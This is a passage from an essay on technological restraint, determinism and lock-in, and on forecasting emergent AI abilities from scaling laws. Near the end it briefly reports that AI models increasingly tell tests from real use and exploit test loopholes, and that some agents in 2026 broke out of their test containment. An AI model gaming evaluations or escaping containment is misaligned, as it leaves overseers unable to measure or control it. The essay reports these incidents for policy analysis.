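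In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that Mechanize's argument is unfalsifiable. If a society develops a technology, Mechanize can say that the advantage was decisive, and if the society gives it up, that the advantage must have been small. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Mechanize sells automation and Drago co-founded a company that favors AI that assists workers. Even so, the argument is circular unless the advantage is judged by what people believed before they made the choice.

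Biological weapons fit Mechanize's argument best. The United States gave them up after Nixon's advisers judged in 1969 that it would lose little by doing so. Soviet leaders expected a large advantage from them and broke the 1972 treaty banning them. Gene editing also fits, because embryo screening already meets most of the medical need. The real test will come if editing can offer parents something that screening cannot, such as protection against common diseases.

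Biologists paused only some of their recombinant DNA experiments, and only for seven months, even though the technology had obvious promise and no substitute. Mechanize concedes that this kind of delay is possible. It is hard to believe that many biologists would have agreed if Berg had asked them to abandon the field for good.

CFCs are the difficult case for Mechanize. Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans existed in 1978, but many refrigerators and air conditioners still had no adequate alternative when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. Once the treaty guaranteed a market for replacements, chemical companies developed them within a few years. Drago makes a similar point about renewable energy, which governments subsidised long before it could compete with coal.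 Restrictions may therefore lead to substitutes as well as depend on them. With CFCs, it helped that producers expected to sell the replacements and that chemists had some idea of where to look.

A weaker form of Mechanize's argument holds. In these four cases, lasting restraint did depend on the sacrifice being small, but governments could sometimes make it smaller. They could also penalize defection, as they did through the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions but not through the Biological Weapons Convention.

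Maas doubts that AI shares the features that made restraint easier in the past. Several abandoned technologies took years of work before anyone could profit from them, and a single institution often controlled the project, so one decision could end it. AI companies can sell each model while they build the next, and if one of them stops, its competitors can serve its customers.

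## Technological determinism, lock-in and competition, 1985–2015

Maas's worry about competing AI companies is a recent version of an old claim that societies have little real choice about technology. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in the 1950s that people who think they are choosing between techniques mostly accept whichever is most efficient. Scholars use the term technological determinism for this family of views, in which technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. By the 1980s many historians and sociologists thought it was false, and they tried to show this by studying how particular machines came to be designed as they were.

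### The bicycle and the electricity grid

The best-known of these studies, a 1984 article by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, is about the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, whose pedals turned the front wheel directly, so that a bigger wheel meant more speed. Pinch and Bijker objected to treating it as a clumsy step towards the modern bicycle, because people at the time did not know what was coming and did not even agree on whether the high-wheeler worked. Athletic young men liked it partly because it was dangerous, but women in long skirts and older men could hardly ride it. John Dunlop introduced his air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders who used it began to win races. After that, most cyclists wanted much the same thing, and by about 1898 the low-wheeled bicycle with a chain and air tyres was standard, nineteen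 years after an early version appeared.

Pinch and Bijker's social constructivism implies that people can steer a technology while they still disagree about what it is for, and that the result depends on who takes part. The Dutch workshops on constructive technology assessment relied on the same idea. But the history of the bicycle is better evidence that social groups shaped the route to the final design than that they shaped the design itself. With a chain and air tyres, a small wheel could be as fast as a large one and much safer, and countries with very different riders ended up with nearly the same machine. Rules still played some part in keeping that design. In 1934 cycling's governing body barred recumbent bicycles, on which the rider lies back, a year after a recumbent broke the record for distance covered in an hour.

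The historian Thomas Hughes thought that society shapes a technology while it is young and that the technology increasingly shapes society as it matures. He called this technological momentum. The idea resembles Collingridge's entrenchment, but Hughes applied it to whole systems, including the engineers, banks and laws that develop around the equipment.

In *Networks of Power* (1983), Hughes compared electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London, where engineers all knew the same physics. Chicago came to rely on one private company with a few large power stations, whereas London had 65 suppliers, 70 stations and ten frequencies just before the First World War, because local authorities guarded their independence. This made power expensive for Londoners. The war made cheap power for factories more urgent, and in 1926 Parliament ordered a national grid. Both constructivists and determinists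 can cite this history, because local politics kept London's supply fragmented for decades but did not prevent its eventual integration.

### QWERTY and its critics

The economic historian Paul David suggested in 1985 that a society might get stuck with a bad technology by accident. His example was the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s and, he said, was laid out to stop early typewriters from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed covered the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work, yet almost nobody switched.

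Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. The Navy had not properly compared similar groups of typists, and Dvorak, then a naval officer, was probably involved in the tests. In a 1956 government trial, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's layout. With further training, they improved less than typists who had stayed with QWERTY. That trial also has its critics, but later ergonomic studies suggest that Dvorak has an advantage of only a few percent, which would hardly justify retraining everyone.

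The same two economists later argued more generally that a historical accident counts as harmful only if someone could have known at the time that a different choice would turn out better, and if the gain would have exceeded the cost of switching. Few of the famous examples meet both conditions. The videotape format VHS beat Betamax, which IIASA, an Austrian research institute, describes as technologically better, but the first VHS cassettes could hold a whole film and the first Betamax ones could not.

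### Arthur's two technologies

Even if QWERTY is a bad example, the mechanism may be real. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where many cars arrive at once and nobody has decided which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road. Joining the majority is now safer, so more drivers switch until everyone uses the same side.

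The published version, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, made this precise. Two kinds of customer, R and S, arrive one at a time in random order and are equally common. Each must immediately buy technology A or technology B and then keep it. R customers naturally prefer A, and S customers prefer B. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already bought each technology, the payoffs are:

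| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R customer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S customer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The letters r and s stand for how much each earlier buyer adds to a technology's value, for example because makers improve it as they gain experience. If both are negative, a technology becomes less attractive as more people buy it, and the two technologies share the market. Hydroelectric power works like this because the best dam sites are used first. If both are positive, one technology eventually takes the whole market.

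Suppose an R customer gets 15 from technology A and 10 from B before anyone else has bought, while an S customer gets 10 from A and 15 from B. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 2 to its value for later customers. If the first three customers happen to be R, all three buy A. The next S customer would then get 10 + 6 = 16 from A and 15 from B, so she buys A despite her initial preference for B, and so does everyone after her. If the first three had been S, B would have won in the same way. In general, an S customer buys A once its lead in buyers exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, which is her initial preference for B divided by the value each earlier buyer adds. Here that is 5/2 = 2.5, so once A leads by three, every later customer buys it.

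In Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns, A's lead is a random walk between two barriers, at plus and minus three in this example. The contest lasts nine customers on average. When the lead is zero, each technology has an even chance of winning, and one R customer raises A's chance to two in three. An observer who knew every customer's tastes but not their order of arrival could not predict the winner.

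The winning technology may also be the worse one, even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Suppose each earlier buyer adds 3 to the value of B but still only 2 to the value of A. Three R customers at the start lock in A as before. After 100 sales, the next R customer gets 15 + 200 = 215 from A, but she would have got 10 + 300 = 310 from B if the first 100 people had bought it.

The model's main lesson for anyone who wants to steer technology is that intervention costs more as the leading technology gets further ahead, which illustrates Collingridge's rising control cost in numbers. With the original numbers, when A leads by three, a subsidy slightly above 1 brings the next S customer back to B and reopens the contest. When A leads by 50, the next S customer needs a subsidy of more than 95. To reopen the contest, a government would have to win over 48 customers in a row, at a total cost of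 more than 2,304 even if all of them happened to be S.

Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo a lock-in. But a government that can make everyone switch at once does not need to pay people to switch individually. In Sweden, where people drove on the left, subsidies for individual drivers who used the right would have caused crashes. Parliament instead decided in 1963 that all traffic would move to the right together, which it did early on 3 September 1967.

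The model leaves out some things that might prevent a bad result. It assumes that nobody owns the technologies, so no firm can sell the better one cheaply at first to build up a lead, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. It also assumes that customers cannot wait or look ahead, although Arthur found that looking ahead can make lock-in worse, because people avoid a technology they expect to lose the competition. The model therefore shows that accidental lock-in is possible, but not how common it is.

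### Dafoe's theory of competition

By then, scholars mostly used "technological determinist" as a criticism. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, later Zaidi's co-author on the Baruch Plan, recalled in a 2025 interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours that when he started his doctorate at Cornell, people in his department told him nobody serious was a technological determinist. He wanted to explain long trends that no one seemed to have chosen, such as the rising speed of transport, and thought that studying individual machines could not explain them.

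In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe treated determinism as a matter of degree. A claim is more determinist the more it holds that technology develops independently of people's intentions and shapes how they live. Several quite different claims count as determinist, and they differ in how much steering they allow.

| Claim | What sets the course | Example | Room for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
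| Technological politics | The aims of whoever designs or builds | Straight Paris boulevards that let cavalry reach rioters | Large, for those who control the design |
| Technological momentum | Past investment and habit | American cities spread out for cars | Large at first, small later |
| Unintended consequences | Nobody | Refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer | Mostly correction afterwards |
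| Military–economic adaptationism | Rivals | Japan after the arrival of steam warships | Whatever competition tolerates |

Dafoe noticed that scholars who studied people and decisions up close usually became constructivists, while those who studied centuries and civilisations leaned towards determinism. He compared them to scientists who study water. Some show that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown stones make waves. Both groups laugh at a colleague who says that the Moon moves the sea, because they can't see the tide by watching a single wave.

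A hypothetical case shows how both can be right. Suppose 50 states decline a useful weapon, and in each generation stronger neighbours conquer or coerce a tenth of the remaining holdouts. A historian of any single generation will find that 90 percent of the holdouts kept refusing the weapon, for reasons of religion, taste or domestic politics. After twenty generations only about six holdouts are left, and a historian of the whole period will conclude that the weapon was unavoidable.

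Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. An inventor can build almost anything, but spreading it takes money, so it has to survive in the market. A society can subsidise an inefficient way of life, but it still has to survive competition with its neighbours. Constructivists often said that a new technology only opens a door. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This competition can shape societies even when conquest is rare, because rulers imagine what rivals might do and reform in advance.

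That last step makes the theory harder to test. If a government adopts a technology without having been attacked, Dafoe can say that it feared an attack, and a constructivist can say that its leaders had come to believe in national greatness. A fair test requires a society that knowingly rejected a useful technology and later adopted it for an observable reason.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe's test case is Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms there in 1543, and Japanese armies used them in large numbers in the civil wars that followed. As he told 80,000 Hours, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. This lasted some 200 years, until Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived in 1853 with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Fifteen years later a new government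 took over and began to copy Western industry as fast as it could. On this account, the Japanese had a real choice about firearms until a stronger power decided to take it away, and isolation by sea gave them longer than a country on the Asian steppe would have had.

Historians have good reasons to doubt the first half of the story. The shoguns did restrict gunmaking, but the samurai kept guns and taught shooting, and villagers used guns to scare animals away from crops. Japan also fought no major war between 1638 and the 1850s, so armies had little reason to improve their weapons. *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), a review of a book by the historian Tonio Andrade, describes a similar decline in China, which did not reject guns but whose artillery, after a long peace, was far behind Europe's by the time of the first Opium War.

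The second half of the Japanese case holds up better. In 1842, after news of China's defeat, the shogunate withdrew its order to fire on foreign ships, and by the time Perry came, one Japanese domain was already casting iron cannon by a Western method. Officials were reacting to a threat before it reached them, as Dafoe's theory predicts. The case is therefore good evidence that foreign pressure can force a society to stop neglecting a useful weapon, though it is poor evidence that a society can deliberately abandon one.

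Guns alone did not determine what happened to the societies that had them. In *Guns and Government*, Morillo (1995) compared sixteenth-century Japan with Europe because both acquired firearms and developed large, disciplined armies. He attributed these armies more to stronger governments, which could raise and drill infantry, than to the weapons. Japan and Europe then diverged because Japan's wars ended in unification while Europe's states kept fighting each other. China had shipyards and an armoured steam fleet but still lost to Japan in 1894–95. Andrade blames the defeat on China's domestic politics rather than its technology.

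*Myths of military revolution* challenges the view that competition within Europe gave Europeans the weapons and tactics to conquer other continents. The features of European warfare that supposedly made the difference were missing from the expeditions sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas, which were small and depended heavily on local allies. This weakens the case for attributing every European success before the nineteenth century to better technology.

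### Competition and adoption since 1820

Two more recent studies look at many countries instead of one. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* reports that since at least 1850 non-Western countries have generally adopted new weapons much faster than other new technologies, as one would expect if military pressure is the strongest kind. The finding also suggests that rulers can often meet this pressure by buying weapons without changing the rest of society, so competition may determine less than Dafoe's theory implies.

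Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* tracks twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries and about two centuries. Countries adopted them faster when power was spread among several states than when it was concentrated in a few. Milner and Solstad argue that new technology harms existing industries, which lobby governments to block it, and that a government will overrule them only if it is more afraid of falling behind other countries. They cite an estimate that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

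Their data contain more than 90,000 observations, but these come from a single international system whose balance of power has shifted only a few times since 1820. Something else that changed at the same times could explain part of the pattern. If the finding is right, it supports Dafoe's argument but also counts against strict determinism, because governments that feel safe can hold a technology back for a long time. They have often done so to protect an old industry rather than the public.

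Dafoe's theory therefore gives reformers two ways to act. Within a country, they can choose freely among options that barely affect its ability to compete, such as the appearance of a bicycle. For anything that gives a large advantage, they have to change the competition itself, either by making an agreement that binds rivals or by finding allies who make weakness less dangerous. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard that can be. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined over the past century, which should leave more room for choice, though he adds that fear of an adversary still influences governments.

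### Nobody at the controls

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion without relying on war. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy run by computer copies of human brains. After dozens of talks about it, he had often heard the objection that such a future could not happen because most people would not want it. Hanson replied in *No One Rules The World* that his listeners were treating the future as an average of everyone's wishes, even though the present contains plenty that majorities dislike. He argued that people understand their options poorly, and that even when they agree, they need large organisations to act together, which are often weak, expensive and out of control. He wrote that "Mostly, no one has been driving the tech train", and that new technology has usually appeared whenever somebody somewhere wanted it enough.

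Arithmetic supports the worry. Suppose 20 groups could each build something dangerous, and each has a 95 percent chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 36 percent. With five groups it is 77 percent. This is one reason nuclear materials, which had few suppliers, were easier to control than most things. But groups that sign a treaty or share a funder do not decide independently, and the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 all held back. Hanson says "mostly", so such cases don't refute him, but they do show that people sometimes accept the disadvantage he describes.

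His advice on steering is modest. He suggests first working out what will probably happen if nobody does anything special, and then discussing what future we want, because the first is the most likely outcome and any proposal to change it needs a baseline. The National Resources Committee had tried something similar in 1937.

Beliefs about inevitability can also influence what happens. Dotson (2015) discusses the antidemocratic slant of determinism and how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. People who are sure a technology is coming will not campaign against it, and the lack of opposition then seems to confirm their belief. Dafoe accepts that people say this about AI in particular, but he thinks reformers who are naive about their own influence waste effort on things they cannot change.

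### If arrival is certain, order may still be open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds one of the most determinist views, but has also made one of the most practical proposals for steering technology. His technological completion conjecture says that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, a ban in one country only leaves the discovery to someone else or to a later generation. The conjecture is hard to refute, because any capability still missing may yet arrive. But it sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of a century, and Polanyi would have said that the rate of change matters as much as the outcome.

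The order in which technologies arrive also matters. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This can reduce risk even if both kinds of technology still arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 30 years and the defence against it in 40, and each unprotected year carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk over the ten-year gap is about 18 percent. Bringing the defence forward by five years reduces it to under 10 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by five years has the same effect, and doing both closes the gap.

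In his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe divided the helpful technologies into safety features such as seat belts, countermeasures such as vaccines, and substitutes such as solar power. Engineers could, for example, have invented the seat belt before the car. He considers the idea very important but doubts that it is easy to apply. Someone has to find two technically possible paths and foresee where each leads. Finding them is hard enough that people who can do it usually start companies. Developing a helpful technology early may also make little difference if the market would have paid for it anyway. People worried about AI safety helped invent the now standard method of training AI models on human ratings of their answers. Dafoe suggests that without them, companies might have had to solve the problem themselves about two years later, because an assistant that ignores instructions does not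 sell. He would therefore put extra effort into safeguards that nobody will buy until it is too late.

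## Emergent abilities and the forecasting of AI, 2020–2026

Changing the order in which technologies arrive, as Bostrom proposed, requires knowing roughly what each will do. With AI this is hard even for the people who build it. Developers can predict one measure of a new model very accurately before training it, but that measure is a poor guide to which tasks the model will be able to do, and a worse one to what people will use it for.

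### What scaling laws predict

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers measure its error by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 80 percent would have a loss of 0.22.

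Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When the models had enough text to learn from, the loss followed a smooth curve:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The loss followed similar curves for the amounts of text and computing. For computing the exponent was only about 0.05, so halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much computing. The returns are small but regular enough for a company to predict how much a larger training run will lower the loss.

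These curves are called scaling laws, though nobody has derived them from more basic principles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats them as descriptions that hold over a limited range, because the slope can differ from one setting to another. Within that range they have worked well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using partial results.

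### Abilities that appear suddenly

A low loss is useful only if it brings abilities that people want. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that particular abilities could appear abruptly while the loss fell smoothly. Its clearest example was three-digit addition by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent.

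They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the average hardly moves. They also saw a problem for policy, because predictable loss speeds up the development of larger models by making them a less risky investment, but the abilities that cause harm are among the things nobody can predict.

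Under the usual definition, from Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They listed dozens of examples, including one in which experts had badly misjudged what the smaller models were missing.

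In the Word in Context test, a model reads two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word means the same thing in both. Random guessing scores 50 percent. The largest version of GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, did no better than that when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested building one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance with essentially the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much computing.

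Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability has a fixed threshold, since a smaller model might acquire it with, for example, better training data. They also suspected that some of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

### How marking can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) developed this suspicion into a general explanation. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the grader gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

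| Accuracy on each token | Wrong tokens expected in 20 | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A tester who counts perfect answers will think the ability appeared between the first model and the second, while one who counts wrong tokens will see steady improvement throughout. The three researchers acknowledged that mistakes are not independent, but treating them as independent produces curves much like the published ones.

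Tests with few questions make the jump look sharper. A model with 0.70 accuracy on each token would give a perfect answer about once in 1,250 attempts. It would most likely score zero on a 200-question test, and the tester would conclude that it could not do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they counted only perfect answers but set many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and found that over 92 percent of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also deliberately produced apparent sudden abilities in image-recognition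 models, which were not known for them, by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row without a mistake.

The paper did not say that emergent abilities are impossible, only that some of the claimed examples were products of the marking.

### Why all-or-nothing results still matter

Wei, one of the people who had named the phenomenon, was unconvinced. He replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that strict marking often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no use to them. Partial credit can also mislead. If the right answer is 9,378, an answer of 1,378 has only one wrong digit but is off by 8,000.

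The reply is stronger for dangerous abilities than for sums. An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a computer network has not broken in. If the table above described steps instead of tokens, an agency that recorded only successful attacks would see almost none from the first model and many from the second. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) makes a similar point with an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps reach about one metre.

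The break-in example also shows that a threshold can move without any change in the model, a shift that a forecaster who studied only the model would miss. Suppose a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, and its users add software that detects a failure and allows one retry. If the retry is as likely to succeed as the first try, the success rate for each step rises to 96 percent, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1 percent to 44 percent.

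The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer's group described what changes inside a series of models, while Wei described what the change means to the people who use them. The smooth measure would help forecasters if they could use it to predict the sudden result, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could, and he noted that even the smooth measure had a kink on at least one task. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*) that the abilities were still unpredictable because Schaeffer's paper did not explain which measures would jump or when.

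### Jumps that survive smoother marking

Later research found some jumps that partial credit does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions to test models at different points in their training. How often the models chose the right answer and the probability they gave it both stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The paper therefore proposed defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. Forecasters would still need to know where the threshold is, but scaling laws could then help them estimate when a model will reach it.

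Luck may also play a part, because training starts from random numbers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in those numbers. On a test of adding longer numbers, their results fell into two separate groups instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous measure. If larger models behave the same way, a jump between two published models may partly reflect which group each happened to fall into. Researchers can train hundreds of small models to see how results vary, but a company that trains one very large, expensive model sees only one result.

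*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which suggests that something in the model had reorganised. The finding may not carry over from these small models to frontier models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes another group of researchers, who conclude that there is nothing truly emergent to explain. They attribute the abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the user's request. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

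### Predicting a threshold in advance

Even if some jumps are real, people might be able to see them coming. The most promising method is to measure very small success rates. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a way to do this, in which a model attempts a problem again and again until it passes. Starting from the scaling law for loss and a few simplifying assumptions, it derives a formula for the success rate:

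success rate ≈ exp(−c·N^−α)

The constants c and α depend on the task. Under the formula, each time the model grows by a given factor, the logarithm of the success rate shrinks towards zero by the same proportion.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a model ten times larger solves it once in 100. The natural logarithm of the success rate has halved, from −9.2 to −4.6. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in size, the next two models will succeed 10 percent and then 32 percent of the time. A test with a few dozen questions would probably score the first two models at zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the third.

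OpenAI used a similar formula for GPT-4. Before training finished, it registered predictions of how often the model would solve short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The company sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and most of its predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because it is difficult or impossible to estimate success rates for problems that small models almost never solve. An agency watching for dangerous abilities would probably care most about such problems.

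Scores on multiple-choice tests were harder to predict than Schaeffer's first paper implied. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve such tests. For about 90 percent of the questions in one school science test, the amount of computing used to train a model was closely related to the probability it assigned to the right answer among all possible responses. When the researchers measured that probability relative to only the answers listed in the question, the share fell to about 40 percent.

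A made-up example shows why. As a model grows, the probability it gives to the right answer may double from 2 to 4 percent. If the probability of one wrong answer rises from 1 to 5 percent, the larger model now gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Switching to a smoother scoring rule did not help much. The result weakens the hope that a better measure will be enough, though the researchers think it may be possible to find scaling laws for the wrong answers as well.

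Some trends in model performance reverse. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether the gambler was lucky or unlucky. Several models did worse on it as they grew larger, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline. GPT-4 instead did much better, and OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

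The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that improvements have since come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from letting a model use more computing to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Scaling laws for the initial training do not directly predict these gains. One response has been to combine many tests into a single scale of capability and extrapolate that. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider this a sound basis for forecasting. However, a combined scale predicts general progress better than any one ability.

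### How the forecasts fared

People have made overconfident forecasts about AI since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recent forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

Forecasts of AI test scores have often been too low. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score by June 2022 on a test of competition mathematics. They expected about 13 percent, and the actual score was about 50 percent. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting, concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

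The most dramatic rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. Humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, it reported a best score of about 0.5 percent for the frontier models then available. On 3 September it reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its like-for-like comparison. Anyone who had taken the March score as a sign that the ability was far away would have been badly wrong within six months, though a rapid rise is a forecasting error only if somebody predicted otherwise. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, so forecasters have to predict the software around a model as well as the model.

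Forecasts of general intelligence have sometimes been too early. Users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, forecast when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. In the spring of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, they expected this within about three years. By July 2026 they expected it in August 2028. The forecast date moved later even as scores on many tests rose faster than experts had expected.

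The question's wording may explain part of this. It requires a single system to meet several specific conditions, including passing for a human in conversation in a particular kind of Turing test and succeeding at an old video game. A company has little commercial reason to build and enter one system for all of them. But the later date is also a reason for caution about inferring general ability from test scores. Developers concentrate on what popular tests measure, so a forecaster can predict the scores correctly and still misjudge how well a model would do other tasks.

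Forecasts several years ahead are less certain still, because small differences in the assumed growth rate compound. Genewein and colleagues, who include Dafoe, estimate that effective computing for AI, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. They warn that this figure could be much too high or too low. Over five years, the total would grow about 3,000 times at a fivefold annual rate and about 3 million times at a twentyfold rate. They therefore doubt that a median forecast is very informative for decisions. Bengio and colleagues think progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

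### Abilities, uses and effects

Predicting a model's abilities is only part of predicting its effects. Some abilities stay unknown even after training, because users can ask a model for anything and nobody has tried the request that would reveal them. Ganguli and colleagues cited AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found prompts that made it discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. The researchers also had language models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. They thought that nobody should use a language model for this, and chose it to show that a harmful use can become available without anyone planning it.

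The social effects of AI depend as much on how people use it as on what models can do. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Nobody could have worked out these figures from tests of models' abilities. The American forecasters of 1937 were also weakest at judging demand.

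If developers underestimate what a model can do, better tests may reveal the mistake before release. If they misjudge only how people will use it, more laboratory testing won't help much, and the first good evidence will come from actual use.

### How much foresight regulation needs

Few rules depend on knowing exactly when an ability will arrive. A rule that forbids the release of models with some dangerous ability requires only an accurate measurement of models that already exist. Measuring an ability is easier than forecasting it, though it has been getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. The agent incidents of 2026, in which some AI systems broke out of the tests meant to contain them, showed that testing can itself be hazardous.

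Rules that take years to write need early warning, and how early it can come depends on what forecasters can extrapolate from smaller models. According to Wei, GPT-4's loss on some tests was predictable from models with a thousandth of the computing, while some abilities are unpredictable even from models with half. If computing grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, those gaps correspond to about three years and less than four months. A legislature that needs two years to act might manage with three years' warning, but not with four months'. For the less predictable abilities, it has to give an agency powers beforehand or decide in advance what should happen if a test detects them. Laws that apply above a certain amount of training computing rely on what is predictable, so they can pick out models that are likely to be capable in general, but not the particular dangers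 of each model.

Regulators also have to rely on developers for the evidence. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety, so nobody outside the company could repeat its forecast. Critics of leaded petrol had a similar problem. OpenAI said it hoped registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. A government could require developers to do this for a list of dangerous tasks, then compare the predictions with the results. The early predictions might be inaccurate, but the comparisons would give officials a record of which abilities developers could foresee.

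To manage AI's social effects, governments need quick and reliable information about use more than long-range prediction. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, and part of his answer still applies. A government that cannot foresee how people will use a model can at least find out within months, for example through regular user surveys and mandatory reports of serious incidents, and so recognise unpredicted problems sooner.

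## The dispute over how fast AI changes society, 2023–2026

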